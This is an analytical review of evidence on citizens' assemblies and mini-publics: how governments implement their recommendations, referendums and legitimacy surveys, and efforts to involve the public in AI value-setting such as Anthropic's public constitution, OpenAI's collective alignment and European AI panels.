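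The rival view is that assemblies give politicians cover. According to Pfeffer, politicians in the Irish cases widely accepted that the law had to change but feared a backlash from their own voters, and the assembly let them share the blame with a group of informed citizens. On this account, the majority wanted change, but that alone was not enough to make it act.

Doyle and Walsh's explanation accounts for which recommendations move forward, while political cover accounts for when. The two explanations conflict only over whether the majority would have acted just as soon without the assembly, which nobody can establish for Ireland.

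The French audit offers better evidence because Pfeffer's team recorded how each recommendation influenced policy. Across all six assemblies, 29 recommendations added something to an existing or planned policy, 29 gave such a policy more momentum, eight introduced an idea that policymakers had not seriously considered, and seven broke a deadlock. Some recommendations could count in more than one category. None made a government abandon a plan or reverse its position. These results are close to what Doyle and Walsh would predict.

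The broken deadlocks support the idea of cover, but they also suggest that an assembly may need only one part of a divided government to agree with it, rather than a majority, if the head of government lets that part win. A French official said the convention's backing let the environment ministry win disputes it would probably have lost to the economy ministry. The official worked on the winning side and had reason to credit the citizens, but the farmland decision shows the same pattern, and several insiders described it independently.

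An assembly can also fail to give politicians political cover. In Berlin, the Green minister who commissioned the assembly used it to pressure her coalition partners, but this had almost no effect. In Austria, the Conservatives removed much of the assembly's authority by questioning whether it was representative.

Pfeffer and Newig argue in *Political embedding of climate assemblies* that some of this strategic use is welcome and that designers should plan for it. Their argument is good where a minister wants to act in the general interest and a well-organized industry is opposed. But a minister with worse aims can use an assembly in the same way. Politicians looking for political cover will also tend to choose questions they expect an assembly to answer as they want, and an assembly that does so will later appear influential.

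### Duties to respond and bodies that last

The mildest remedy is to require the government to reply. Scottish law did so, and the government published a 162-page response in December 2021. Assembly members met for an extra weekend the following February to discuss it and issued a statement. In Berlin, the minister committed the government to "comply or explain". Of the 128 recommendations from these two assemblies, two were effective. France, whose government had no comparable legal duty, produced 48 effective recommendations.

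This shows that a government can satisfy a duty to respond without changing policy. A long response may even hide how little has changed, if most of it describes existing programs. Duties to respond could still be useful, because both governments might have done even less without one. Einhauser suggests that agreeing in advance on rules for government responses might help. Such rules could require a government to list separately, for each recommendation, what it was already doing, what it will now do differently and what it refuses to do. The auditors had to reconstruct this information through interviews.

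The Scottish and French members met again to judge what their governments had done with their recommendations. The French members' low marks received a great deal of press coverage, and Pfeffer believes such public criticism increased the convention's effect. The Scottish members had met entirely online and were little known, so their statement put little pressure on anyone. Following up can also discourage the members themselves. CAST's *Using citizens assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025) reports that bad experiences can leave members more doubtful that assemblies influence policy, although many become more supportive of deliberation in general.

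One of Einhauser's interviewees proposed that officials and members meet to discuss the draft recommendations. Officials would point out what the government already does, and members would say where this falls short. Such a meeting could have removed much of the duplication in the Scottish report. But it would also give officials a chance to talk members out of inconvenient ideas. Galván and Zografos found that French members lost influence in this kind of joint work with the government.

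A more ambitious remedy is a permanent body. In 2019 the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking Community, which has about 80,000 inhabitants, created a Citizens' Council of 24 members chosen by lot. The council picks subjects, convenes a separate assembly for each, and monitors what happens to the recommendations. Parliament has to discuss them with the citizens and give reasons if it rejects any. Almost everywhere else, politicians choose the subjects and decide how long to follow up on the recommendations.

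There is little evidence that permanent citizens' bodies raise implementation rates. Pfeffer's audit can't be used to test this because all six assemblies in it were temporary, and he cites research warning that making participation permanent is no "magic bullet". A higher rate in East Belgium would be hard to interpret, because a parliament willing to create a permanent council is probably more willing than most to follow its advice. The council may also choose subjects on which agreement is easy, to keep parliament's goodwill. To account for both possibilities, auditors would have to record what parliament was planning before each assembly met, as Pfeffer's team did, and compare the subjects the council chose with those it rejected.

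Courant proposes that the government promise from the start to hold a referendum on the whole report, as Canadian provinces did on electoral reform. Voters would then make the final decision instead of politicians, though they may also say no, as they did in British Columbia. Pfeffer raises the possibility of letting assemblies delay or veto laws, put items on parliament's agenda, or form a second chamber. These powers would make an assembly less dependent on ministers' goodwill. But governments and parliaments would have to grant them, and most of those in the audit did not act even on non-binding advice.

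## Surveys of the wider public: whether outsiders accept the result

Most voters in a referendum on an assembly's proposal have heard little of the evidence that its members heard, which makes a referendum the hardest test of whether the wider public accepts an assembly's work. Few assemblies' proposals reach a referendum, so researchers have also relied on surveys, some of which include experiments.

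### Nine referendums

British Columbia's assembly recommended the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates in districts that elect several members. A later assembly in Ontario preferred a mixed system that tops up local seats from party lists. For the referendum to pass, both provinces required 60 percent of the vote and a majority in 60 percent of electoral districts, while Ireland requires only a simple majority.

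| Referendum | Proposal | In favor | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2005 | single transferable vote | 57.7% | 60% |
| Ontario, 2007 | mixed system with party lists | 36.9% | 60% |
| British Columbia, 2009 | single transferable vote again | 39.1% | 60% |
| Ireland, 2015 | same-sex marriage | 62% | over 50% |
| Ireland, 2015 | presidential candidates from age 21 | 27% | over 50% |
| Ireland, May 2018 | ending the ban on abortion | 66% | over 50% |
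| Ireland, October 2018 | removing the offense of blasphemy | 65% | over 50% |
| Ireland, 2024 | wider definition of the family | 32% | over 50% |
| Ireland, 2024 | recognition of care within families | 26% | over 50% |

Three of the nine passed, all of them in Ireland. British Columbia's first vote would also have passed under the Irish rule. The tally is a poor estimate of how often voters agree with assemblies, because governments choose which proposals go to a vote and may rewrite them first, as Ireland's did in 2024. But it does show that voters don't always back what a group of ordinary citizens recommends. British Columbia's assembly approved its proposal by 146 votes to 7, yet support among voters fell from 58 percent in the first vote to 39 percent in the second, four years later. The assembly's endorsement was the same both times, so something else must have caused the drop. One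 difference was that the 2009 ballot paper named the existing system as the alternative.

The Irish successes may owe more to social change than to the assemblies. In *The death of conservative Ireland?*, Elkink, Farrell and colleagues (2020) attribute the abortion result mainly to declining churchgoing and a more liberal generation. In 1983, 67 percent of voters put the ban into the constitution, and almost the same share removed it in 2018. In the researchers' exit poll, 87 percent of voters under 25 wanted it removed, compared with 30 percent of those over 75. Voters also relaxed the rules on divorce in 2019 by a larger majority than any in the table, though no assembly had considered the question.

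### What Irish voters knew about the assembly

An assembly could still help voters understand what they are deciding. *Does deliberation Help deliver informed electorates* (Suiter and Reidy, 2019) examines how well people's votes matched their underlying values in three Irish referendums. Political scientists call a good match "correct voting". Someone who thinks abortion is always wrong, for example, votes correctly by voting against legalising it. The match was closer when a mini-public had preceded the referendum, and it improved as Ireland became more used to mini-publics.

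There were only three referendums, so their topics could explain this as easily as the mini-publics could. Most people know where they stand on abortion and which vote fits their view, but they may have no idea how their values bear on a more technical amendment.

Suiter (2018), in *Lessons from Ireland's recent referendums*, also reports that close to 90 percent of voters felt they fully understood the issues in the marriage and abortion referendums, compared with 47 percent in an earlier vote on children's rights. The 47 percent figure covers only No voters, as she acknowledges, and people who find a proposal confusing are probably more likely to vote against it. Both figures measure how well people thought they understood the issues, which may differ from how well they actually understood them.

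The exit poll tested knowledge of the assembly more directly. Interviewers questioned 3,779 people as they left polling stations and gave about a third of them three statements to judge. The two true statements were that randomly selected citizens had discussed abortion in the Citizens' Assembly and that experts had informed the discussion. The false one was that only citizens in favor of repeal had taken part.

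Elkink and colleagues used a statistical model to compare voters of similar age, education, religion, party and attitude to abortion. Among the 771 voters analysed, each additional correct answer went with about 40 percent higher odds of voting Yes. For someone otherwise equally likely to vote either way, that means a 59 percent probability of voting Yes instead of 50 percent. When the researchers counted unanswered questions as wrong, the probability was only about 54 percent.

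The researchers conclude that the assembly "contributed to the decisive outcome", but the correlation between knowing about the assembly and voting Yes does not show this. People who follow politics closely would know more about the assembly and might have been more likely to vote Yes for other reasons. The researchers could not adjust for general political knowledge, because the questions measuring it were put to different voters. The false statement in the poll also resembles opponents' complaint that the assembly was biased toward repeal. A No voter who believed this might well have marked the statement true and been counted as less informed, so her view of abortion could have shaped her measured knowledge of the assembly. Farrell and colleagues note that knowledge also played a part in the votes on the Canadian assemblies' proposals, which failed.

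The assembly could have decided the result by informing voters only if about a quarter of Yes voters would otherwise have voted No. The polls show no shift that large. In early 2017, before the assembly had voted, 62 percent of people with a view favored repeal. The average across 13 polls up to the referendum was 65 percent, and 66 percent voted Yes. Farrell and colleagues reply that earlier Irish referendums had shown how easily a well-funded No campaign could sway opinion. The assembly may therefore have helped preserve an existing majority, but a single poll on the day of the vote can't show whether it did.

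Involve's *The Citizens' Assembly Behind The Irish Abortion Referendum* (2018) compares the assembly's vote with a newspaper poll and the referendum result. The assembly voted by 64 percent for abortion without restriction as to reason. Soon afterwards, in May 2017, the poll found that 23 percent of the public wanted abortion to be legal in all circumstances. A year later, 66 percent of voters removed the ban. Involve, which runs assemblies itself, suggests that the public reached a similar view to the assembly's once it had time to consider the matter. But the three figures come from different questions. Someone who wanted abortion on request up to 12 weeks but not afterwards could have said no to the pollster in 2017 and voted Yes in 2018 without changing her mind.

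### Experiments on how a decision was made

In a typical survey experiment, everyone reads about a political decision, but researchers randomly vary whether the description includes a mini-public, such as a citizens' assembly, and what it was like. Respondents then rate how fair or legitimate the process was.

Germann (2025), in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, tested how 1,308 people react to a mini-public that doesn't match the population. Involving a mini-public could make the process seem substantially more legitimate, but even a minor imbalance in its membership removed much of the gain, and a larger one could remove all of it.

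This is a problem for organizers because chance alone often produces small imbalances. The Irish abortion assembly had a large one, since a far smaller share of its members than of the public opposed change. Voters might have trusted it less if they had known, but researchers didn't publish those figures until two years after the referendum. Everyone in an experiment reads about the panel's membership, while the public mostly learns about it from journalists or from campaigners who dislike the result. The damage to trust therefore depends on whether anyone draws attention to the imbalance.

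Most earlier experiments described an idealized mini-public and did not consider what happens when politicians reject its advice. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2024) tested this in a survey experiment in Ireland and found that the gain in legitimacy can disappear when they do. If the gain only disappears, the government is no worse off than if it had never convened an assembly, but it is worse off if people resent the refusal.

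The audits of climate assemblies found that governments often reject recommendations or come close to doing so. People Powered reports that just learning about an assembly makes people trust their government and fellow citizens more, but this probably depends on what they hear about the government's response, which governments can partly control. A Berlin resident who read only the city's official reply, which claimed success for nearly all of the assembly's recommendations, would have had little reason to feel let down.

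### Accepting an unwelcome decision

An average gain in legitimacy can hide how opponents of a decision react. If a mini-public raises the average rating by one point on a ten-point scale, everyone's rating may have risen by one point, or ratings may have risen by two points among the half of the public that likes the decision and not at all among the other half. The mini-public has made the decision easier for opponents to accept only in the first case.

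Pilet, Bol and colleagues surveyed people in 15 Western European countries for *Public Support for Deliberative Citizens' Assemblies Selected through Sortition* (2023). Support was highest among people who had less education, felt less competent in politics and distrusted elites, the citizens whom advocates most hope to win back. But their support depended partly on whether they expected an assembly to produce policies they liked.

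Paulis, Pilet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fair Enough?* that earlier research had found people care more about the content of a policy than about who decides it or how. In their own experiment, they told respondents about the profile of the members of the climate assembly that Luxembourg's government commissioned in 2022. People who had been neutral or hostile toward mini-publics became more willing to accept the proposals when they learned that the assembly fairly represented groups they belonged to. Those who already liked mini-publics were more sensitive to a lack of social and political diversity.

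So a well-chosen membership can win over some people who doubt the procedure, but they may not be the people who oppose the policy, since someone can be suspicious of assemblies and still agree with this one's proposals.

The Irish exit poll offers a little evidence about people who actually lost. It asked voters to rate their trust in the Citizens' Assembly from 0 to 10. Elkink and colleagues did not detect lower trust among No voters than among Yes voters of similar age, religion and party, whether or not they also adjusted for attitudes to abortion. Some opponents may therefore have trusted the assembly while rejecting its conclusion. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizable gap, and comparing people with similar religious habits would hide any distrust shared by regular churchgoers, most of whom voted No.

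### Who people think represents them

*Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) reports two British surveys, of 1,151 and 576 people, on which traits make outsiders feel represented. Respondents saw pairs of invented assembly members and chose which would represent them better. Most traits had an even chance of matching the respondent's own, so the researchers could measure how much each mismatch lowered a member's chance of being chosen.

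For an assembly with a general task, respondents cared by far the most about a candidate's political party. For one on climate change, they cared most about how concerned a candidate was about the climate if they were not told the candidate's party. When they saw both, party mattered most, followed by climate concern. Demographic traits generally mattered less, although young people cared a good deal about age. In the general task, respondents aged 16 to 29 were 21 percentage points less likely to choose a candidate from a different age group, while older respondents were 10 to 12 points less likely to do so.

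Organizers usually balance the demographic traits and leave out the political ones. To test whether other quotas would also balance climate concern, the researchers drew 250 panels of 40 people from their own respondents under each set of quotas. With no quotas, an average of nearly four members would have had to be replaced for the panel to match the whole pool's levels of concern. Demographic quotas did not reduce this number, and adding a quota for party barely did. Quotas on climate concern itself reduced it to between one and two.

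The survey question probably exaggerated how much likeness matters to people. It asked for the candidate who "shares a similar background, experiences, and concerns", which gave respondents little reason to choose someone unlike them who had good judgment. In the second survey, 261 people wrote an answer when asked what else would matter. Their most common suggestions were qualities such as listening and openness, though only 27 people mentioned them. Respondents also judged candidates one pair at a time, so their choices don't show what mix of members they would want in an assembly. A Green voter may want another Green as her own representative and still think an assembly should have members from every party.

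### Deferring to people nobody elected

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving citizens' assemblies power. Supporters often claim both that an assembly mirrors the population and that discussion gives its members better-informed views. Lafont questions these claims, arguing that if discussion works, the members' final views are no longer those of the population. Everyone else would have to accept a conclusion they may not share, because of arguments they have not considered. She calls this blind deference and thinks it is incompatible with self-government. If the assembly instead concludes what the public already believes, it risks being "superfluous".

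Suppose 40 percent of the public supports a proposal, and support among an assembly's members rises from 40 percent at the start to 70 percent at the end. An opponent outside the assembly can infer that about half of the members who began with her opinion changed their minds. She cannot tell whether she would have changed hers, and the vote gives her no argument that she could evaluate for herself.

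*Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* makes the related objection that legitimacy requires citizens to demand justifications from those in power, and that mini-publics can weaken this demand because they are so useful to the authorities. It favors a change in political culture instead.

Lafont would keep assemblies but have them speak to the public instead of deciding for it, for example by drawing attention to arguments the majority has overlooked. The Irish abortion process was fairly close to this, since voters had a year to debate the assembly's recommendations and then decided themselves. A stronger objection to the Irish process is that the assembly was unnecessary, because most people with a view already supported removing the ban, though the assembly may still have influenced the law that replaced it.

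Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that assemblies should have real power. She regards people chosen by lot as representatives in their own right, in a system where everyone has an equal chance of being chosen. She would also let people outside an assembly propose laws and challenge its decisions through a referendum. Defenders of assemblies can add that voters also defer to parliaments. Few voters know why parliament passed most of the laws they live under, but they do not usually regard those laws as illegitimate.

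The comparison with parliament only partly answers the objection about blind deference, because voters can remove a government but not an assembly. A right to call a referendum would go further, because citizens who had some idea of what the assembly decided, and could overturn it, would not be deferring blindly if they let it stand. But collecting signatures takes money and organization, so in practice the right might be usable mainly by groups that already have both.

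Voters can also defer reasonably without being fully informed. They often take cues from parties and churches. As Elkink and colleagues explain, a voter who knows that a group shares her preferences can reasonably follow its lead, because she will probably vote as she would have after more study. An assembly could serve as this kind of cue if voters knew what members who initially shared their opinions had concluded, and why. The Irish assembly could hardly have helped opponents of change in this way, because so few of its members shared their view.

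## Citizens' panels held on AI so far

Public bodies and universities have convened mini-publics to discuss policy on AI and related technology. AI companies have mostly asked people online, one at a time, how a chatbot should behave. The table lists six of these exercises.

| Exercise | Participants | What they did | Who decided what to do with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | about 1,000 US adults | proposed rules and voted online | the project's researchers and Anthropic |
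| European panel on virtual worlds, 2023 | 150 | discussed for three weekends | European Commission |
| Belgian panel on AI, 2024 | 60 | discussed for three weekends | Belgian government |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | about 1,000 in 19 countries | ranked chatbot answers alone | OpenAI |
| Assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | discussed for two weekends | no single body |
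| European panel on democratic resilience, 2026 | about 150 | discussed in three sessions | European Commission |

### The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland

The EPFL AI Center, at the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI in November 2025 with researchers at the University of Geneva. It had 40 members and met on four days, making it about the size of a citizens' jury.

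EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organizers wrote to 7,000 random addresses. A questionnaire about AI was filled in by 734 people, and 177 of them, or 2.5 percent of those invited, volunteered for the assembly. A weighted lottery then chose members to match targets for age, sex, education and political position as closely as possible.

| | All respondents | Volunteers | Members |
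|---|---|---|---|
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the political right (8 to 10 on a ten-point scale) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The volunteers included too many graduates, but the lottery overcorrected and left too few on the panel. The shortage of people on the right hardly matters in a group this small, where 8.1 percent means three people. A skew in attitudes to AI would matter more. Every volunteer had already told the organizers how they felt about AI, whereas the organizers of the French climate convention, for instance, lacked such information about attitudes to climate change. But the lottery did not use the volunteers' answers, and the report does not compare them with those of other respondents.

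Members spent the first weekend hearing speakers and identifying eight groups of issues. On the second, they cut these to five, split into five working groups to draft proposals, and debated and voted on the drafts together. In a final questionnaire, 39 members rated respect in the discussions at 10.1 out of 11 on average. They also viewed AI more favorably than before, but without a comparison group it is unclear whether the speakers, the discussion or something else caused the change.

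Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave the opening introduction to AI, spoke again the next day, and is listed first in the report among the people who organized and ran the assembly. Members later recommended lasting public funding for AI research and development, citing EPFL as one example. Similarly, the French climate convention recommended a larger role for the council that hosted it. The Swiss members may well have wanted this funding anyway, since 57 percent of the survey's respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10 percent trusted technology companies. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but an institution that stands to gain from a recommendation should probably have someone else give the introduction.

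Other proposals included a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a label for work made by humans, a right for authors to refuse AI use of their work, and a tax on providers whose systems cause lasting job losses. The report gives no vote counts, so readers cannot tell whether the tax passed narrowly or almost unanimously. It also mentions 20 proposals, but the final text lists 19.

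Almost all of the proposals concern what governments, schools or employers should do. The members came closest to an AI value question in the preamble, where they opposed letting AI make decisions in their place. That leaves open whether an AI system may, for example, book a medical appointment without asking, or only suggest one. The EPFL AI Center's summary for the public, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, describes the proposals as centered on privacy, transparency and "meaningful human control", but the members did not specify in any of the 19 proposals what human control would require.

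No public authority commissioned the assembly or promised to respond to it. The organizers describe the results as a basis for further academic and political work, so there is no commitment for an auditor to check them against.

### The charge of citizenwashing

*Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) examines the European panel on virtual worlds and the Belgian panel on AI. Petit and Oleart use "citizenwashing" to mean creating the impression that citizens have shaped a policy when their input had no real chance of changing it. They attended every session of both panels, took notes, spoke to organizers and members, and catalogued the experts.

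The first panel concerned the metaverse, a term for shared three-dimensional environments online. The Commission asked members what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", thereby assuming that such worlds should be developed. Commission staff were the largest group of experts, followed by academics, then company representatives and consultants. The organizers showed a promotional film in which the carmaker Renault praised its own industrial metaverse, and offered no critical view alongside it. Members got answers to their questions only at the end of the first weekend, along with comic answers from an improvised theatre group, and one member was still asking for a definition of the metaverse on the last weekend.

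The panel produced 23 recommendations. More than a quarter concerned research, innovation, development and the labor market. Only one mentioned binding legislation, and only one mentioned penalties for companies.

The Belgian government held its panel in early 2024, while it chaired the Council of the European Union. The organizers gave the 60 members no briefing paper but circulated a list of books, films and television series that included a book by the president of Microsoft and the dystopian series *Black Mirror*. In a session on defense, a moderator cut off a member who said the speakers kept referring to the war in Ukraine but not to Israel's use of AI in warfare. More than 40 experts took part, but Petit and Oleart found no trade unions and no critics from digital rights groups among them.

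Most seriously, the organizers told the researchers that they had changed the speakers for the last weekend because members had been so critical of AI in the early sessions. It is normal to add a speaker when members have heard only one side, but according to Petit and Oleart, no expert had attacked AI outright, so the organizers were trying to correct the members' opinions.

The members finished with nine general "visions". Petit and Oleart report that the economic parts mostly called for private investment, low taxes and partnerships between government and business. They argue that both panels endorsed existing European policy, which technology companies had lobbied to shape.

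The observers have good evidence of steering, but the similarity between the panels' results and existing policy adds little to it because, as they acknowledge, citizens may simply agree with the policy. Both panels also wanted Europe to compete with foreign technology, which Meta and Google would be unlikely to ask for, although light regulation would suit them. The term "citizenwashing" also implies an intention to mislead, but an organizer who believes that AI is good for Europe could make the same choices without one. The observers could follow only the French-speaking working groups in Belgium. They also favor a more confrontational democracy in which parties and unions take part, so they were probably quicker than others to notice a lack of conflict.

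The Swiss exercise offers a rough comparison. In its survey on priorities for AI policy, economic considerations received only 6 percent of the choices. The Swiss members proposed a new tax on some AI providers, while the Belgian visions favored low taxes. This fits the suspicion that the European organizers' choices affected the results, but the panels also considered different questions in different countries. A better test would be to ask a second panel, drawn by the same lottery, a question that allowed members to reject the technology.

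Neither European panel had a clear effect on policy. In its July 2023 strategy for virtual worlds, the Commission acknowledged the first panel but cited the panel's recommendations mostly where they supported the Commission's own arguments. The Belgian organizers promised to pass on the visions but called the panel a message to society as well as to politicians. European negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, before the Belgian panel met.

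The Brussels Times reported that a later Commission panel of about 150 randomly selected citizens from all 27 member states discussed AI alongside social media, media literacy, political transparency and other subjects, and made 23 recommendations on "democratic resilience". The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work and build on the European Democracy Shield, an initiative it had presented in November 2025. An auditor will therefore need to separate what the panel added from what the initiative already contained.

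### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic shapes the behavior of its chatbot, Claude, partly with a written list of principles called a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to train an experimental model on a constitution based on public votes.

About 1,000 American adults took part, recruited to be broadly representative in age, gender, income and region. They submitted 1,127 statements about how AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them, or about 38 each. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026), which reports these figures, calls the process deliberative. But participants heard no experts and did not discuss the statements in groups, so the project was closer to an opinion survey in which respondents can write some of the questions.

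According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers used the votes to select statements, then grouped them and rewrote them by hand as principles. The final constitution had 75 clauses. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) names four people who did this, the same four who had designed the project. Their task was much like that of the lawyers at the French climate convention, who turned members' ideas into legal texts, and even careful rewriting of this kind can change what a rule requires.

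The experimental model did not become a product, though Anthropic later credited the project with one principle, on disability rights, in the constitution of its commercial models. *C3AI* notes that researchers had not yet tested how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle, so the public's votes may have changed the experimental model's constitution more than its behavior.

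Even a model that follows its constitution has to interpret it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who must choose between several plausible readings when a case is new. Suppose the public votes that AI should respect people's choices, and a terminally ill woman asks a chatbot to help her decide whether to request assisted dying. The chatbot could follow the principle by setting out the arguments on each side or by urging her to see a palliative-care doctor first, and the vote does not settle which it should do.

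### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, and asked them about specific AI answers. Participants had to be able to read English, and OpenAI acknowledges that this and other criteria made the group less representative. It does not mention choosing them by lottery.

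Each participant saw five to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree, with four possible answers to each. They ranked the answers and explained their choices, but did not discuss them with one another. One prompt asked for an explicit novella about honeymooners in Santorini, according to Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, a partial copy of OpenAI's page.

OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed more about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

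The 80 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds if it counts agreement on pairs of answers, as such measures often do, because a random ranking would agree on half the pairs on average. A model can also score that high while disagreeing with a participant about which answer is best. If the participant ranks four answers A, B, C, D and the model ranks them B, A, C, D, they agree on five of the six pairs, or 83 percent. The model had been trained on data about human preferences, so part of the agreement may have come from that training rather than from the text of the Model Spec.

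OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into new rules. An AI model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants', and a researcher read the responses and also proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on generating political content. According to OwnYourAI, a firm that sells AI services, OpenAI did not adopt two other changes, which would have allowed erotica for adults and political content tailored to particular groups.

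OpenAI had reasons to be cautious. A participant judging one political message would not see the danger of a system producing millions, each aimed at a different voter, and OpenAI notes that participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety. But a mini-public could have heard about and discussed both risks before giving its view. OpenAI's staff instead considered them after the participants had finished, and did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. Members of the French climate convention at least voted on the legal versions of their ideas.

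This input changed the rules for a commercial product, which neither the European panels nor the Swiss assembly did, but the company kept control of those rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that a group of staff from different departments approves the final text. It describes collective alignment as one source of public feedback, alongside criticism from users and others.

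OpenAI also says that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, so a change to the document may reach users late or not at all. In March 2026 it published tests that measure how well its models comply. An auditor could use similar tests to compare a model's behavior before and after a change the public requested.

Meta and Stanford University run community forums that come closer to a mini-public. The forums use the format of a deliberative poll, and Meta decides what to do with the answers.

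### Weighting training feedback by lottery

Sana and colleagues propose using the lottery at a different stage, when the model is trained. Companies commonly show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a model to produce more answers like the preferred one. These raters are seldom representative of any population. Sana and colleagues would correct for this with the algorithm that organizers use to select citizens' assemblies.

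Suppose ten people compare two answers to the terminally ill woman's question. Answer A sets out the arguments on each side, and answer B urges her to see a palliative-care doctor first. Six of the eight raters under 50 prefer A, and the other two prefer B. Both raters over 50 prefer B. If half the population is over 50, a panel of four needs two people from each age group. Both older raters are then certain to be selected, while each younger one has a 25 percent chance.

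| Whose feedback counts | Share of the training signal favoring A |
|---|---|
| All ten raters equally | 60% |
| All ten, weighted by their chance of selection | 37.5% |
| Only the four people on one panel drawn by lot | 0%, 25% or 50%, depending on the draw |

In the second row, the six raters who prefer A have a combined weight of 1.5 out of 4. Sana and colleagues call this method a "Soft Panel" and the one in the last row a "Hard Panel". They prove that the two give the same result on average over many draws. Two people now supply half of the signal, which is a risk because the weighting magnifies their opinions even if they are unusual for their age.

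Sana and colleagues tested both methods on an existing dataset of 1,394 raters from several countries. They drew a panel of 145 that roughly matched American adults on seven traits, including age, religion and education, and used the feedback to train small versions of Meta's Llama models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then wrote 3,000 questions based on the 75 clauses of Anthropic's public constitution and ranked the models' answers by how well they followed it.

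For the largest model, the version trained on all raters lost to the Hard Panel version in 62 percent of comparisons and to the Soft Panel version in only 52 percent. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative feedback brings a model closer to the public's values.

The results support this conclusion only weakly. If representativeness explained the improvement, the two methods should have done about equally well, because they have the same training objective on average. The researchers drew only one panel for the Hard Panel version, so its advantage may partly be luck. They also trained this version for fewer steps and got the same ranking, which rules out the explanation that it had learned more from its smaller dataset. The Soft Panel's small gain is also hard to interpret, because its formula stops people who rated many answers from counting more than others, and the version trained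 on all raters had no such correction.

Only 56 of the 145 panel members lived in the United States. Yet the Hard Panel version also won 58 percent of comparisons against a version trained on 230 raters whom the dataset's creators had marked as representative of the country. It would be surprising if a mostly foreign panel represented American values better than those raters did. A test with human judges and several panels of Americans would be more informative.

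Even a perfectly matched panel of raters would not be a mini-public in the usual sense, because its members never meet. Matching their demographic traits also may not balance their opinions. In the British surveys by Kalayci and colleagues, demographic quotas did nothing to balance concern about the climate.

### No binding ruling yet

None of these exercises both asked a group chosen by lot to deliberate on one disputed behavior and required a company to follow its decision. OpenAI asked participants about specific answers but did not have them deliberate, and the Swiss and European members deliberated mostly about what governments should do. In every case, the company or public authority could ignore the result.

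Several proposals would go further. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, wants a randomly selected council to choose the constitutions that AI models must follow to qualify for American federal contracts. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, suggest assemblies that would decide whether companies may use people's data to train AI. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI calls for citizens' deliberation to become part of international AI governance.

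It is also unknown whether two panels would give the same answer to the same question about AI values. A company could test this fairly cheaply by asking several small panels, drawn by the same lottery, how a chatbot should answer the terminally ill woman. If most of them chose the same reply after hearing the same evidence, the company would have some reason to think that the answer did not depend on who was selected.

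## How far the record carries over to AI value questions

The best evidence on how citizens' assemblies handle contested moral questions comes from a few national cases, above all Ireland's assembly on abortion law. AI value questions differ from the abortion question in several ways.

| | Abortion in Ireland | AI value questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | one | possibly hundreds |
| Familiarity | a public dispute for over thirty years | often new to most people |
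| Technical facts | medicine and law, with many independent experts | how AI systems behave, which their developers often know best |
| Time | 13 months from the assembly's votes to the referendum | years for some questions, days for others |
| Public affected | one country | users in many countries |
| Commissioning body | the state | possibly the company that sells the system |
| Final check | referendum | usually none |

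AI raises more value questions than mini-publics could answer, though this doesn't make any single answer less reliable. The Irish assembly needed five weekends for abortion alone. A developer could put only a few questions to a panel, and might choose those on which it has little to lose. A panel could instead approve one long document covering everything, but its members would then have to accept or reject many provisions together, as members of the French climate convention did when they voted on measures in blocks.

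Assembly members are easier to steer on unfamiliar questions. People who know least about a subject tend to change their opinions most, and hardly anyone has a long-held conviction about whether a chatbot should pretend to have feelings. But people answering a quick survey on an unfamiliar question are mostly guessing, so a few days of learning may improve their answers more than it would on abortion.

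Technical difficulty is a weaker objection, because Irish assembly members coped with fetal medicine and constitutional law. But they could hear from doctors and lawyers who did not depend on the government for their facts. With AI, the developer often holds the test results, and outsiders may be unable to check them. An assembly could partly solve this by hearing from testers with their own access to the system.

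A company can spend a year working out how its chatbot should talk to dying people, which leaves time for an assembly, but it can't wait that long to decide whether to withdraw a system that has started giving dangerous advice.

It is harder to claim that a panel represents everyone when the public is the whole world. A global panel of 100 would have one member for roughly every 80 million people, and only about twenty countries have that many, so most countries would usually have nobody on it. This is true even though a random sample of 100 people is about as accurate for the world as for Ireland. The world also has no parliament or electorate to confirm the result. National panels avoid both problems where the rule can differ by country, as it can for assisted dying, but both problems are much more serious for questions that need a single global answer.

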